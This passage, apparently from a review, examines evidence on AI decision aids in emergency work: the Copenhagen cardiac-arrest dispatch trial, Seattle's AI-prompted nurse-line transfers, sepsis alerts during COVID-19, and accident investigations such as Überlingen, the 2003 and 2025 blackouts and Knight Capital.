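The marking also favoured the AI. Dcruz and colleagues had merged some of the original damage categories, so that minor damage counted as "major damage" in a satellite image but as "no damage" in a drone image. A participant could therefore lose points for correctly seeing minor damage. The AI had learned these conventions from tens of thousands of labelled images, while the participants had only a short practice session.

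Some of the results contradict each other. Dcruz and colleagues report that the AI got a perfect score of 5 in 1,736 of 1,809 scenarios, but that its average score was 1.4. Even if it had scored −5, the lowest possible score, in all the others, its average would have been 4.6.

More importantly, the experiment did not test a human-machine team. The AI's decision-making part received confidence scores from image and text classifiers, but the participants did not. iHLS writes that the system offers meaningful support to human teams, but no participant worked with it. The experiment shows that a trained classifier can sort disaster images more accurately than people new to the categories, which is useful for clearing a backlog of pictures. It does not show whether a rescue coordinator would make better decisions with the system.

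In *Serious Games as a Validation Tool for PREDIS*, experts and non-experts played a disaster simulation game using a decision aid that estimates what an affected area will need and helps to select suppliers. With the aid, non-experts decided almost as well as experts, within an hour of the simulated disaster. This result would matter most where no expert is available, but it does not show that the aid helps experts.

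### What a simulator can reproduce

Some recent work on air traffic control and power grids examines how to test AI systems with their operators. *AIRHILT* (2025) describes an open simulator that combines radio messages, tower and aircraft cameras and radar data, so that researchers can watch how pilots and controllers with an AI aid respond to a conflict. Researchers can vary the noise, visibility and traffic in its six families of scenarios. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) discusses using a regulated assessment framework for AI agents that control air traffic.

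Operators in a power grid control room already use a tool called GridOptions, which offers them a set of plans for relieving overloaded lines. They choose a plan and carry it out themselves. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) calls the tool one of the first AI aids in a grid control room and describes this use of AI as still in its infancy. Because GridOptions proposes actions, it is beginning to cross the boundary at which the meta-analysis found recovery hardest. A simulator study could test whether operators who have used the tool for months can still devise a plan when it offers none.

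Simulators can reproduce the screens, the conversation within a crew and some of the physical stress, as the paramedics' cortisol levels showed. For simple tasks, the participants may not need to be experts. The NRC ran three large experiments with novices on common control-room tasks and then confirmed the findings with formerly licensed operators in a full-scope simulator. The same may not hold for complex emergencies, where experts depend on patterns they have spent years learning.

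Long experience with a reliable machine is much harder to reproduce in a simulator, which also cannot recreate the knowledge that a real patient may die or an inquiry may follow.

The need for surprise also limits how much data each participant can provide. After the first system failure, participants expect another, so each person provides only one good observation of an unexpected takeover. If 5% of operators would fail to take over in time, an experiment with 22 operators would have about a one in three chance of recording no late takeovers. Even if all 22 succeeded, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 13%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was below 1%, researchers would need about 300 operators, all of whom took over in time.

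## AI in live emergency calls and hospital alerts

AI is spreading quickly through live emergency services. Carey (2026) reports in *Survey* that 42% of 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating it. Very few services have compared calls handled with and without AI. Copenhagen's service did so for cardiac arrest and found almost no difference.

### The Copenhagen trial

Copenhagen's emergency medical service covers 1.8 million people and takes about 130,000 emergency calls a year. Its dispatchers are nurses and paramedics with six weeks of training in call handling. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial, run there from September 2018 to December 2019, of software that analysed live calls.

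Every second, the software recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest from everything said so far and flagged the call if the probability passed a set threshold. In a random half of the flagged calls, a conspicuous alert appeared on the dispatcher's main screen. In the other half, the software recorded the time of the alert without showing the alert to the dispatcher. Dispatchers could ignore an alert, but if they accepted it, they had to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle immediately.

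The software processed 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 concerned a cardiac arrest that no ambulance crew had witnessed. It flagged 85.0% of these arrests, while dispatchers recognised 77.5%. However, only 17.8% of its alerts were correct, compared with 55.8% of the dispatchers' suspicions. Fewer than 1 call in 100 concerned an arrest, so most alerts were false even with a specificity of 97.4%.

These figures almost matched those from an earlier test on recorded calls (sensitivity 84.1%, specificity 97.3%), so distribution shift was not the problem in Copenhagen. The recordings came from the same service, which probably meant that the language, the callers and the dispatchers' way of asking questions had changed little.

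The main comparison covers 654 calls in which the software flagged an arrest and the Danish Cardiac Arrest Registry confirmed it.

| Outcome | Alert shown (318 calls) | Alert hidden (336 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 103 seconds | 102 seconds |
| Dispatcher started CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |
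| Average time to CPR instructions | 151 seconds | 149 seconds |

None of the differences was statistically significant (p = 0.15 for recognition). A rough calculation from the counts puts the effect on recognition between about 2 percentage points worse and 7 points better. The alerts may have helped a little, but they did not make anyone faster.

### Why the alerts changed so little

Blomberg and colleagues attribute the result mainly to dispatchers not acting on the alerts, and say that in hindsight they should have given the dispatchers more training. The timing supports this explanation. When the alert was displayed, dispatchers recognised the arrest an average of 20 seconds after it appeared, compared with 22 seconds after it would have appeared when it was hidden. They seem to have continued with their questions and reached their own conclusion at their own pace. In 22 calls, they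 never recognised the arrest despite the alert.

The dispatchers had good reason to be sceptical, because more than 80% of the alerts they saw were false. An alert adds something only when the dispatcher doesn't already suspect an arrest, and those alerts were wrong even more often. Across both groups, dispatchers failed to recognise 54 of the enrolled arrests, while the software raised 4,283 false alerts. Dispatchers wrongly suspected an arrest in only about 700 calls, so in at least 3,500 of the false alerts they had rightly seen no arrest. An alert that contradicted the dispatcher was therefore right only about once in 70 or 80 times, so rarely that anyone would soon stop second-guessing themselves because of one.

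Ignoring the alerts may still have been the wrong policy. Dispatchers were already sending the full cardiac arrest response to nearly two-thirds of the calls behind the false alerts, presumably because the patients sounded very ill. Blomberg and colleagues calculate that obeying every alert would have added 1,519 such responses, an increase of 2.7%, and led dispatchers to recognise the other 54 arrests. That is 28 extra responses for each extra arrest recognised. Many people would accept that trade-off, though it leaves out the strain on a small number of physician-staffed vehicles and the callers who would be told to give chest compressions to someone whose heart was beating.

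The design of the trial also left little room for improvement. It included only calls in which the software had flagged an arrest, and people tend to recognise the arrests that software can recognise. Dispatchers recognised 77.5% of arrests across all processed calls, but 90.5% of the enrolled ones without seeing an alert. The researchers had sized the trial to detect an improvement of 10 percentage points, which would have required dispatchers to recognise more than 100% of the arrests. If the alerts had helped dispatchers recognise half of the arrests they were missing, a trial of this size would have had about a two in three chance of detecting the improvement.

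Little room for improvement can explain why the alerts had only a small effect on recognition, but not why they had no effect on speed, since dispatchers could have gained 20 seconds by believing the alert. By the usual estimate for cardiac arrest, a 20-second delay reduces the patient's chance of survival by about 3%. Some dispatchers may have spent the time asking whether the patient was breathing, a sensible check that would explain why the alerts saved no time.

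The source of the software's information may also matter. *To explain or not to explain?*, a case study of the Copenhagen system, reports that the software analyses the dispatcher's questions as well as the caller's answers. A dispatcher who asks whether the patient is breathing normally may already suspect an arrest, and the software's alert may partly reflect that suspicion, though the trial did not test this.

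Two features of the trial could have made the effect of the alerts harder to detect. The same dispatchers handled calls with and without alerts, so they may have learned from the alerts and done better on the calls without them. Overloaded servers also failed to process a quarter of all calls, which gave staff little reason to build their routine around the alerts.

The trial cannot show how false alerts affected dispatchers' work. The researchers excluded 4,588 of the 5,242 randomised calls from the comparison, mostly because there had been no cardiac arrest. A full comparison of those calls would show whether the alerts led to more needless ambulance runs or distracted dispatchers from another emergency, such as a stroke.

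### Trials since Copenhagen

Speech recognition and language models have improved greatly since 2019, so the software's accuracy is now mainly of historical interest. A current system would probably raise fewer false alarms, and dispatchers might then take its alerts more seriously. Another live trial would be needed to test this, and there have been few. *Use of artificial intelligence in the out-of-hospital care settings*, a review from May 2026, found that studies planned in advance to follow live use were uncommon in dispatch and described one randomised trial on recognising cardiac arrest. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) calls for real-world evaluation before dispatch centres use such systems routinely.

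A Swedish trial has since tested the software in a different job, helping nurses decide the order of low-priority patients when more patients needed an ambulance than there were ambulances free. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) covered adults whom a dispatch nurse had already judged to be low priority. Nurses ranked them either with the help of a machine-learning risk score or in their usual way, and the main outcome concerned who got the first available ambulance.

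An aid is more promising here than in the Copenhagen calls. The nurse has to put somebody first, so even a modest improvement in ranking can change a decision, and a wrong score changes the order of the queue instead of adding an ambulance run. The nurse also has time to look at the score because the patients are already waiting. But the outcome measured is still a dispatch decision, and a better order in the queue does not necessarily mean fewer patients deteriorate.

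Other projects have stayed further from live calls. In *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues (2022) planned to interview people in and around the Welsh ambulance service and write a safety case for cardiac arrest detection software. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Two of the six researchers worked for Corti, the Danish company that makes the software. In Norway, Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues (2026) evaluated a stroke recognition model on past calls in *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls*. Such tests can measure a model's accuracy but not how dispatchers will respond to it, which was the problem in Copenhagen even though the model remained accurate.

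### Seattle: prompts to send less help

Seattle uses Corti's AI for nearly the opposite purpose. Since December 2023 it has analysed all of the Fire Department's 911 medical calls and alerted dispatchers when a caller seems suitable for a nurse line in Texas, according to Beekman's *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (2026). The city's ambulance contractor, American Medical Response, runs the line. Its nurses can give advice, arrange a virtual appointment, send the caller to a clinic by car or order an ambulance. Fire chief Harold Scoggins told the city council that the department introduced the line because it had "only so many units" for a rapidly rising number of calls, according to KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026).

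Which human error is more dangerous depends on what the system is for. In Copenhagen, a dispatcher who ignored a correct alert left a cardiac arrest unrecognised, and one who followed a false alert sent unneeded help. In Seattle, following a wrong prompt can leave a seriously ill person waiting, while ignoring a correct one only sends an ambulance unnecessarily. Overreliance is therefore the greater danger in Seattle, and a busy dispatcher has a reason to agree with the prompt because transferring the call frees both the line and an ambulance crew.

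Transfers to the nurse line rose by 32% after the prompts began. Corti had announced a 50% rise in 2024, and the department corrected the figure in May 2026. Neither figure shows whether the extra transfers were appropriate. Some of the increase may reflect the growing number of calls. If the prompts caused the rest, dispatchers may have been sending ambulances to people who did not need them before, or they may now be transferring people who need an ambulance.

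The department wanted its dispatchers to use the nurse line at more similar rates. Michael Sayre, the department's medical director and one of the Copenhagen researchers, hoped the prompts would achieve this, but according to a report on a talk he gave in 2025, they did not. The prompts may have raised every dispatcher's rate without reducing the differences between them, or some dispatchers may have followed the prompts while others ignored them. Sayre still said that the work had "validated that this AI system can work" and that the next step was to use it for more serious calls. The evidence he had described does not support that step, because neither an increase in transfers nor continued inconsistency shows that the prompts are safe even for minor complaints.

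When Beekman asked in May 2026, the department had no measures to publish showing whether the AI was improving outcomes for callers. Part of the difficulty in measuring this predates the AI. When the nurse line opened in 2022, the department exempted ambulances ordered by its nurses from the city's time standards and stopped tracking how long they took. A caller wrongly diverted by a prompt can therefore wait hours without appearing in any city statistic.

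Even a service that tracked harm could miss an increase if it looked only at the average rate. In a hypothetical case, dispatchers transfer 1,000 callers a year to a nurse line before the prompts are introduced, and 2% of them, or 20 people, need an ambulance quickly. Transfers then rise by 32%, and 6% of the 320 additional callers need one quickly. The overall rate rises only from 2% to 3%, but the number of transferred callers who need an ambulance quickly nearly doubles, from 20 to 39. An evaluation would have to follow the callers whom dispatchers transferred only because of a prompt. It could identify them, for example, by recording what the dispatcher intended to do before the prompt appeared.

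In the best-known case of harm on the nurse line, a 71-year-old woman waited more than ten hours for an ambulance in 2022 after a dispatcher transferred her, although she called 911 back several times. She died without receiving care, according to the lawsuit that her estate brought against the city and the contractor. The AI prompts were not involved, since they began more than a year later, but the case shows the harm a wrong transfer can cause. Her ambulance was exempt from time standards, and that exemption was still in force in 2026.

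The contractor settled the lawsuit that summer, as Beekman's *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* reported after a council committee questioned fire officials in September. Scoggins stressed that the decision to transfer "still rests with the dispatcher", and dispatchers face no penalty for ignoring a prompt. Both are real safeguards, but how often dispatchers overrule the prompts, and how often they are right to, would be better evidence of who is in effect deciding. Officials told the committee that the University of Washington was evaluating the program, but did not immediately give details. Sayre has an appointment in the university's emergency medicine department, so the findings will be more convincing if the evaluators are independent of him.

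In November 2026, it emerged that a technology officer in the city government had warned the department about bias as early as 2019. Her recommendations, which included planning to share details with the public, apparently led to almost no action, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026). EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026) reports that her memo covered accents, disabilities and race, and that experts now want the department to suspend the AI until a public evaluation is complete. The concern about accents is a form of distribution shift. Software trained mostly on fluent callers may do worse with a caller who speaks halting English, and average performance across all calls would hardly show the difference.

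The city did publish Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026), dated 31 August, which reviews a different Corti product. In a pilot of at least six months, an app transcribes conversations between ambulance crews and patients, and a language model picks out details for the medical record. Crews tell patients about the app beforehand and turn it off if a patient objects. Callers got no such notice for more than two years that software was prompting dispatchers.

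Stressed paramedics in the simulator recorded things that had not happened, and the app could correct such errors. But in the pilot, the crew's own notes are the "source of truth", and the crew corrects the transcript before the language model uses it. A paramedic who misremembers a blood pressure reading could therefore change a correct transcript to match the mistake.

### New Orleans: acting alone on a narrow task

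In New Orleans, software made by Carbyne handles some 911 calls without a person. It can answer a call only if every call-taker is busy and the caller is within about 200 metres of a crash that someone has already reported. If it determines that the caller is reporting the same crash, it can give information or updates. Otherwise, it passes the call to a human dispatcher. The city's 911 agency had been using the software for about two years when a newspaper headline in the summer of 2026 suggested that AI would replace its call-takers, which the agency denied, according to TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026).

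Without the software, callers would wait in a queue. Suppose a motorway crash brings in 20 calls almost at once, and two call-takers need a minute for each. Someone who rings just afterwards about a cardiac arrest waits ten minutes. If the software takes 16 of the 20 calls, the wait falls to two minutes. The cardiac arrest caller benefits most, without ever speaking to the software, and most of the people who do speak to it are reporting something dispatchers already know.

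The danger is in calls that only look like duplicates. A driver beside the wreck may be the first to notice that a passenger has stopped breathing or that fuel is leaking, and a person 150 metres away may be reporting a separate emergency. If the software misclassifies one caller in 100 and the city has 5,000 such calls a year, 50 people with something new to report will get an update instead of a dispatcher. These figures are also invented, but the agency could find the real ones by having staff listen to a sample of the calls the software closed.

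Of the uses described so far, this one is the least demanding for the human-machine team. Nobody has to weigh an alert against their own judgement during a call, and a caller with a different problem should reach a person. The limits also make failure easy to define, which is much harder for a prompt that a dispatcher may or may not have followed.

### Sepsis alerts when COVID-19 arrived

Hospitals have used automatic alerts on a much larger scale than dispatch centres, and the pandemic changed their mix of patients within weeks. Many of the alerts are for sepsis, in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. A delay of hours in treating it can be fatal. One widely used tool, the Epic Sepsis Model, comes with the patient-record software of the US company Epic. It repeatedly calculates a risk score from vital signs, test results and other records, and each hospital sets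 the score that triggers an alert.

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts in the three weeks before and after the hospitals cancelled elective surgery in the spring of 2020. Patient numbers fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%.

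Patients recovering from planned operations, who are mostly fairly well, disappeared from the hospital, and at the same time people with COVID-19 took some of the beds. The loss of surgical patients can raise the share of patients with alerts but not the number of alerts. Suppose a hospital has 500 surgical patients, 3% of whom set off alerts, and 500 sicker patients, 15% of whom do. That makes 90 alerts, or 9% of patients. If 350 surgical patients go home, about 80 alerts remain, and the share rises to 12%. The 43% rise in total alerts must therefore have come from the patients who were in the hospital, either because they were sicker or because COVID-19 caused the fever, fast breathing and abnormal blood tests that the model links to sepsis.

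The count does not show how many of the additional alerts were wrong. Severe COVID-19 can itself cause sepsis, so some of them identified patients in real danger. But antibiotics, a standard early treatment for sepsis, do nothing against a virus, so the same alert now required a different response. Nurses also had to answer the alerts in the weeks when they had the least time. The harm from each false alarm, as weighed in the earlier calculations, therefore rose along with the number of alerts.

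In April 2020, staff at the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a sepsis prediction model because of spurious alerts (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Switching it off also stopped the correct alerts, but the hospital probably lost little. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021) evaluated the model on more than 38,000 stays at the hospital from before the pandemic. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Because the model was already weak before COVID-19 increased its spurious alerts, the episode is poor evidence of how a sudden shift in patient data would affect a good model.

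### What newer sepsis studies add

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found a further weakness in the Epic model at Michigan. Using scores from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked a patient who developed sepsis above one who did not 87% of the time. This fell to 62% using only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Using only scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture, a test for infection, the model did about as well as guessing. Much of its apparent skill came from data that existed because a clinician was already worried. The dispatchers' questions may have created the same problem in Copenhagen.

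Other systems have done better. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared patients with sepsis before and after two emergency departments in San Diego introduced a model called COMPOSER. The in-hospital death rate was 1.9 percentage points lower afterwards. The study had no randomised control group, so other changes in care could account for some of the difference. When a patient's data look too unlike its training data, COMPOSER gives no score and labels the case indeterminate, which would be valuable in a crisis. In an epidemic of a new disease, such a model might give no score for many patients, but staff would at least know that it had not scored them.

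The strongest evidence that a sepsis alert can save lives comes from a trial of a very simple one. In *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues (2024) randomised the order in which 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals switched on an alert based on three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. Among about 60,000 patients, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the alert, after statistical adjustment. The trial ran from October 2019 to July 2021, overlapping with the pandemic. This makes the result more relevant to emergencies but harder to interpret, because more wards had the alert in later months, when the patients and their treatment had also changed.

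### How quickly a service could notice a shift

A surge in alerts is easy to detect. In a hospital with 500 patients, 9% of whom normally set off an alert each day, the daily count would usually be between about 32 and 58. If the share rose to 21%, the count would be 105, and a simple chart of daily counts would show the change on the first day, before anyone knew which alerts were correct.

A rise in missed emergencies takes far longer to detect, because a missed case produces no alert to count. If the sensitivity of the Copenhagen software had dropped from 85% to 75%, the drop would typically have begun to stand out from chance only after about 50 confirmed arrests. At the rate in the trial, that would have taken a little over three weeks, plus the time to match calls with the cardiac arrest registry. A service with a tenth as many calls would need more than seven months, and by then a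 storm, a heatwave or the first wave of an epidemic would be over.

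## Accident investigations: aircraft, power grids and markets

Accident investigators know how the event ended and work backwards through recordings, computer logs and testimony. The five cases here are a mid-air collision, two blackouts and two market failures. Nearly all the machines involved were conventional automation that followed fixed rules, so the cases don't show how often AI makes mistakes. They are still relevant to AI because they show how people cope when a machine contradicts them, stops working unnoticed or acts faster than they can, and those problems don't depend on how the machine works inside.

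### Überlingen: two instructions, seven seconds apart

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo plane and a Tupolev 154 passenger jet were flying at the same height on crossing courses over southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Each plane carried TCAS, a collision warning system that works independently of the ground. It first alerts the crew to nearby traffic and then, if a collision threatens, tells them to climb or descend. The systems on the two planes coordinate so that they tell one crew to climb and the other to descend.

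BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, reconstructs the last 50 seconds from the flight recorders, radar and radio.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS announces traffic in both cockpits |
| 21:34:49 | The controller instructs the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; the Tupolev's pilot is already starting down |
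| 21:34:59 | A Tupolev copilot points out the instruction to climb; the captain replies that the controller is guiding them down |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledges it |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller does not notice the message |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev, still descending, to climb faster |
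| 21:35:32 | The planes collide, killing all 71 people on board |

The copilot who noticed the contradiction had no official function on that flight. He questioned the descent twice, and nobody took up his point.

The controller knew even less about the conflict than the crews did. TCAS did not send its instructions to the ground, so he could learn of them only by radio. The Boeing's crew reported their instruction 23 seconds after it came, because the captain was alone at the controls while his copilot was in the lavatory, and the radio channel was busy. Part of the report coincided with a call on the controller's other workstation. By then he had turned back to a delayed Airbus, believing he had resolved the conflict. He had also told the Tupolev's crew that the other plane was to their right, when it was to their left.

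Maintenance work that night had switched off the visual conflict alert on his radar screen, and nothing on the screen showed that it was off. An audible alert sounded at 21:35:00, but nobody in the control room noticed it. A controller in Karlsruhe had received an alert more than two minutes before the collision and tried to telephone Zurich, but could not get through. The second Zurich controller was resting, a night-time practice that management had tolerated for years.

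### Whose instruction prevails

The Tupolev's crew did not break a clear rule. The wording of the crew's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, and the crew had never practised with TCAS in a simulator. International rules were incomplete and partly contradictory. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that national regulators and equipment makers had interpreted them differently.

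Three months after the collision, BFU recommended that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) require pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller instructs otherwise, unless doing so would be too dangerous. ICAO has since adopted that order of priority. Once a crew reports a TCAS instruction, controllers must also stop directing that plane until the crew reports that the conflict is over.

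Giving the human controller the final say would probably not have prevented this collision. Under that rule, the Tupolev's crew would have descended as he instructed, and the Boeing's crew would still have followed TCAS and descended, because he had given them no conflicting instruction. A TCAS-first rule would have sent the planes in opposite directions. TCAS could coordinate both crews within seconds, but the controller could not because he did not know about one of the manoeuvres.

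This supports giving a machine authority over a narrow task for a short time. In Inagaki's analysis of aborted takeoffs, too, the computer should decide only in the last moments. TCAS has a single purpose, and according to the BFU findings quoted by FlightGlobal, its design allows no response to an instruction except following it. An AI system that advises on many kinds of emergency and may become less accurate when conditions change would need its own evidence before getting the same priority.

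A good priority rule still leaves two problems. First, people may not comply, and an automated plan needs to allow for that. TCAS kept instructing the Tupolev to climb although the plane was descending. Second, the controller could not know that his authority had passed to TCAS, so BFU recommended that ICAO develop a way to send TCAS instructions to controllers automatically.

### Ohio, 2003: no alarms, no alarm

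People had too little time to respond in the collision, whereas in the blackout of 14 August 2003 they had more than an hour but did not know they needed it. The blackout, the largest in North American history, began at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, and spread to eight US states and Canada.

FirstEnergy's alarm and logging software failed at about 14:14, according to the official chronology as summarised by BTW Media. The grid was still within its operating limits. Nearly 52 minutes later, at 15:05:41, the company lost its first high-voltage line to contact with a tree. More lines failed and voltage fell for another hour before the failure became an uncontrollable regional cascade.

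The operators could have acted effectively throughout that hour. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*, the final investigation found that FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of its system in the Cleveland area. But cutting off part of a city is drastic, and operators need strong evidence to do it. Without alarms, the operators' screens didn't show that evidence. When an alarm system is silent, operators can easily assume that nothing is wrong.

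One FirstEnergy operator was already worried about low voltage at 13:13 and asked power plants for support, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout*. But dispatchers thought the readings were in line with past ones. The regional grid operator might have caught the problem, but it had trouble with its own monitoring. An analyst there had serviced a tool that updated its data every five minutes and failed to restore it properly. The analyst then went to lunch thinking the tool was running, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. The two organisations should have checked each other, but both were missing information without knowing it.

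A lack of alarms can itself be a warning if people know how many to expect. Suppose a control room normally gets 12 alarms an hour, at random times. A 20-minute period would then pass without an alarm less than 2% of the time. Real alarms come in clusters, so the true figure would be higher, but software could still flag an unusually long gap. A simpler safeguard is to send a test alarm every few minutes and have a separate device sound if one fails to arrive. This would also suit an AI system that screens emergency calls, because its screen would be blank both when it had stopped working and when there were no emergencies to report.

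The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), the industry's standards body, rejected the idea that the software caused the blackout. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) placed responsibility on the people and organisations whose decisions had left the system exposed, for instance by failing to keep trees away from the lines. This finding suggests that better software alone would not have been enough, but working alarms would have given the operators about an hour to make up for those earlier decisions.

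### Spain and Portugal, 2025: less than a minute

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. A 49-member panel convened by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, conducted the final investigation. Experts from two unaffected operators led the panel, but ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* shows that its members included a representative of Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator whose decisions were under review.

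Excessive voltage caused the blackout by making power plants disconnect to protect their equipment. Operators can lower the voltage by connecting shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power (power that sustains electric and magnetic fields instead of doing useful work). Many power plants also absorb reactive power, so when they disconnect, the voltage rises further and more plants disconnect.

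Half an hour earlier, power and voltage had begun swinging across the grid, first at 12:03 and again at 12:19. The operators followed established procedures, reducing exports and reconnecting transmission lines. The swings stopped, but both measures raised the voltage. The swings had also made the voltage drop at times, so the operators had disconnected some of the shunt reactors they would soon need.

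From 12:32:00 the voltage rose quickly. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), plants supplying 355 megawatts disconnected at 12:32:57, followed by another 727 megawatts at 12:33:16 and 928 more about a second later. By 12:33:21 Spain's ordinary power lines to France had disconnected, and three seconds later the system collapsed. The operators had 57 seconds between the start of the rapid rise and the first large loss, and 27 more until the collapse.

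Operators switched the reactors by hand. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and there was no time to connect the rest. The panel's simulations showed that a larger reserve of voltage control could have prevented the cascade, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. The panel recommended automatic control of the reactors, which a local controller can provide without AI by reacting to a voltage reading. France already switches about half of its comparable equipment automatically, according to EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026).

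Other automatic systems worked as designed but did not help. Spain and Portugal had emergency schemes that disconnect customers when the grid's frequency falls, a sign that generation is too low for demand. The schemes activated, but Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) explains that disconnecting customers raises the voltage, and high voltage was the original problem. The schemes did not rely on a model that could go out of date, but fixed rules can also fail when an emergency differs from the ones their designers had in mind.

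### When the clock started

The operators had one minute or two hours, depending on which event should have prompted them to act. At 12:22 the voltage began to rise across the country, and they started reconnecting reactors. They also decided to start a gas-fired power plant in the south to help control the voltage, but the fastest one available needed an hour and a half and would have been ready at 14:00. The grid collapsed 11 minutes after the voltage started to rise.

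Red Eléctrica maintains that nothing significant happened before noon and blames much of the collapse on power plants that absorbed less reactive power than the rules required. EPRI, a US research institute, describes large voltage swings all morning, including an episode at about 10:30 that disconnected some large customers. If the operators had ordered the same plant then and it had started as quickly, it would have been running by noon, before the first big oscillation. EPRI's sponsors were Iberdrola and Endesa, which own power plants, so both accounts come from interested parties. Spain's government also faulted the operator's preparations. Minister Sara Aagesen said earlier action on voltage could have avoided the point of no return, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *Spain voltage control insufficient April blackout* (2025). Red Eléctrica learned the evening before the blackout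 that a plant reserved for voltage control would be unavailable, and chose not to replace it, Argus Media reported.

The operators were busy that morning, which may have made the danger harder to see. EPRI counts more than 100 manual switching actions that affected voltage. In one ten-minute period, operators disconnected 17 reactors, reconnected five lines and twice changed a setting on the direct-current link to France, an average of one change every 25 seconds. Software that checks whether the grid could survive another failure typically runs every five to 15 minutes, so its latest result could already be out of date. No public report shows which of these tools the Spanish control room had or what they displayed. According to pv magazine, operators had no live display of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what the plants supplied.

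Recorded phone calls suggest that the operators knew they were short of voltage-controlling plants in the south. They mentioned the market's merit order, which ranks plants by price, as an obstacle to getting more. EPRI could not tell whether they believed they had the authority to depart from it. A warning from an AI system at 10:30 would have helped only if someone had felt free to spend money to act on it.

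### Five seconds in Chicago, 45 minutes at Knight

In markets with automatic trading, investigators have seen both a successful automatic stop and a slow manual one. On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell and recovered within about half an hour, in what became known as the flash crash. Staff of the US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed it in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

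At 14:32 a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. This created a feedback loop, because high-speed trading firms bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the trading volume and made the program sell faster. If volume rose from 10,000 to 50,000 contracts a minute, for example, the program would go from selling 900 a minute to 4,500, even if no new long-term buyers had appeared.

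At 14:45:28 the futures exchange in Chicago automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds, because further sales would have moved the price too far. When trading resumed, prices stabilised and then began to recover. The pause was too short for anyone to diagnose the problem, but it gave traders and programs time to place new orders. The timing makes it likely that the pause caused the recovery, though a single case cannot prove it.

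The pause in futures trading did not protect individual shares. It stopped buyers and sellers together, but many trading firms' systems had stopped by themselves when prices moved abnormally, which took away buyers and left sell orders in place. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those of moments before, some at a cent a share, and the exchanges later cancelled them. As at Überlingen, a sensible automatic response by one party could do harm when the others acted differently.

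Knight Capital, a US trading firm, had no such automatic stop on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the company, a technician had installed new software on seven of its eight order-routing servers but not the eighth. The new software reused a setting that, on the eighth server, activated a function nobody had used for years. When the market opened, that server kept sending orders without registering that it had already filled the customers' requests. In 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, which cost Knight over $460 million.

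Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault between 8:01 and the market opening at 9:30. The firm had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them. Once trading began, staff could see that something was wrong but not which part of the system was causing it. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked correctly, which activated the old function there too and increased the losses. Knight had no written procedure for such an incident, and its staff looked for the fault while the system kept trading, although they could have disconnected it first.

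### Could AI shorten a financial crisis to minutes?

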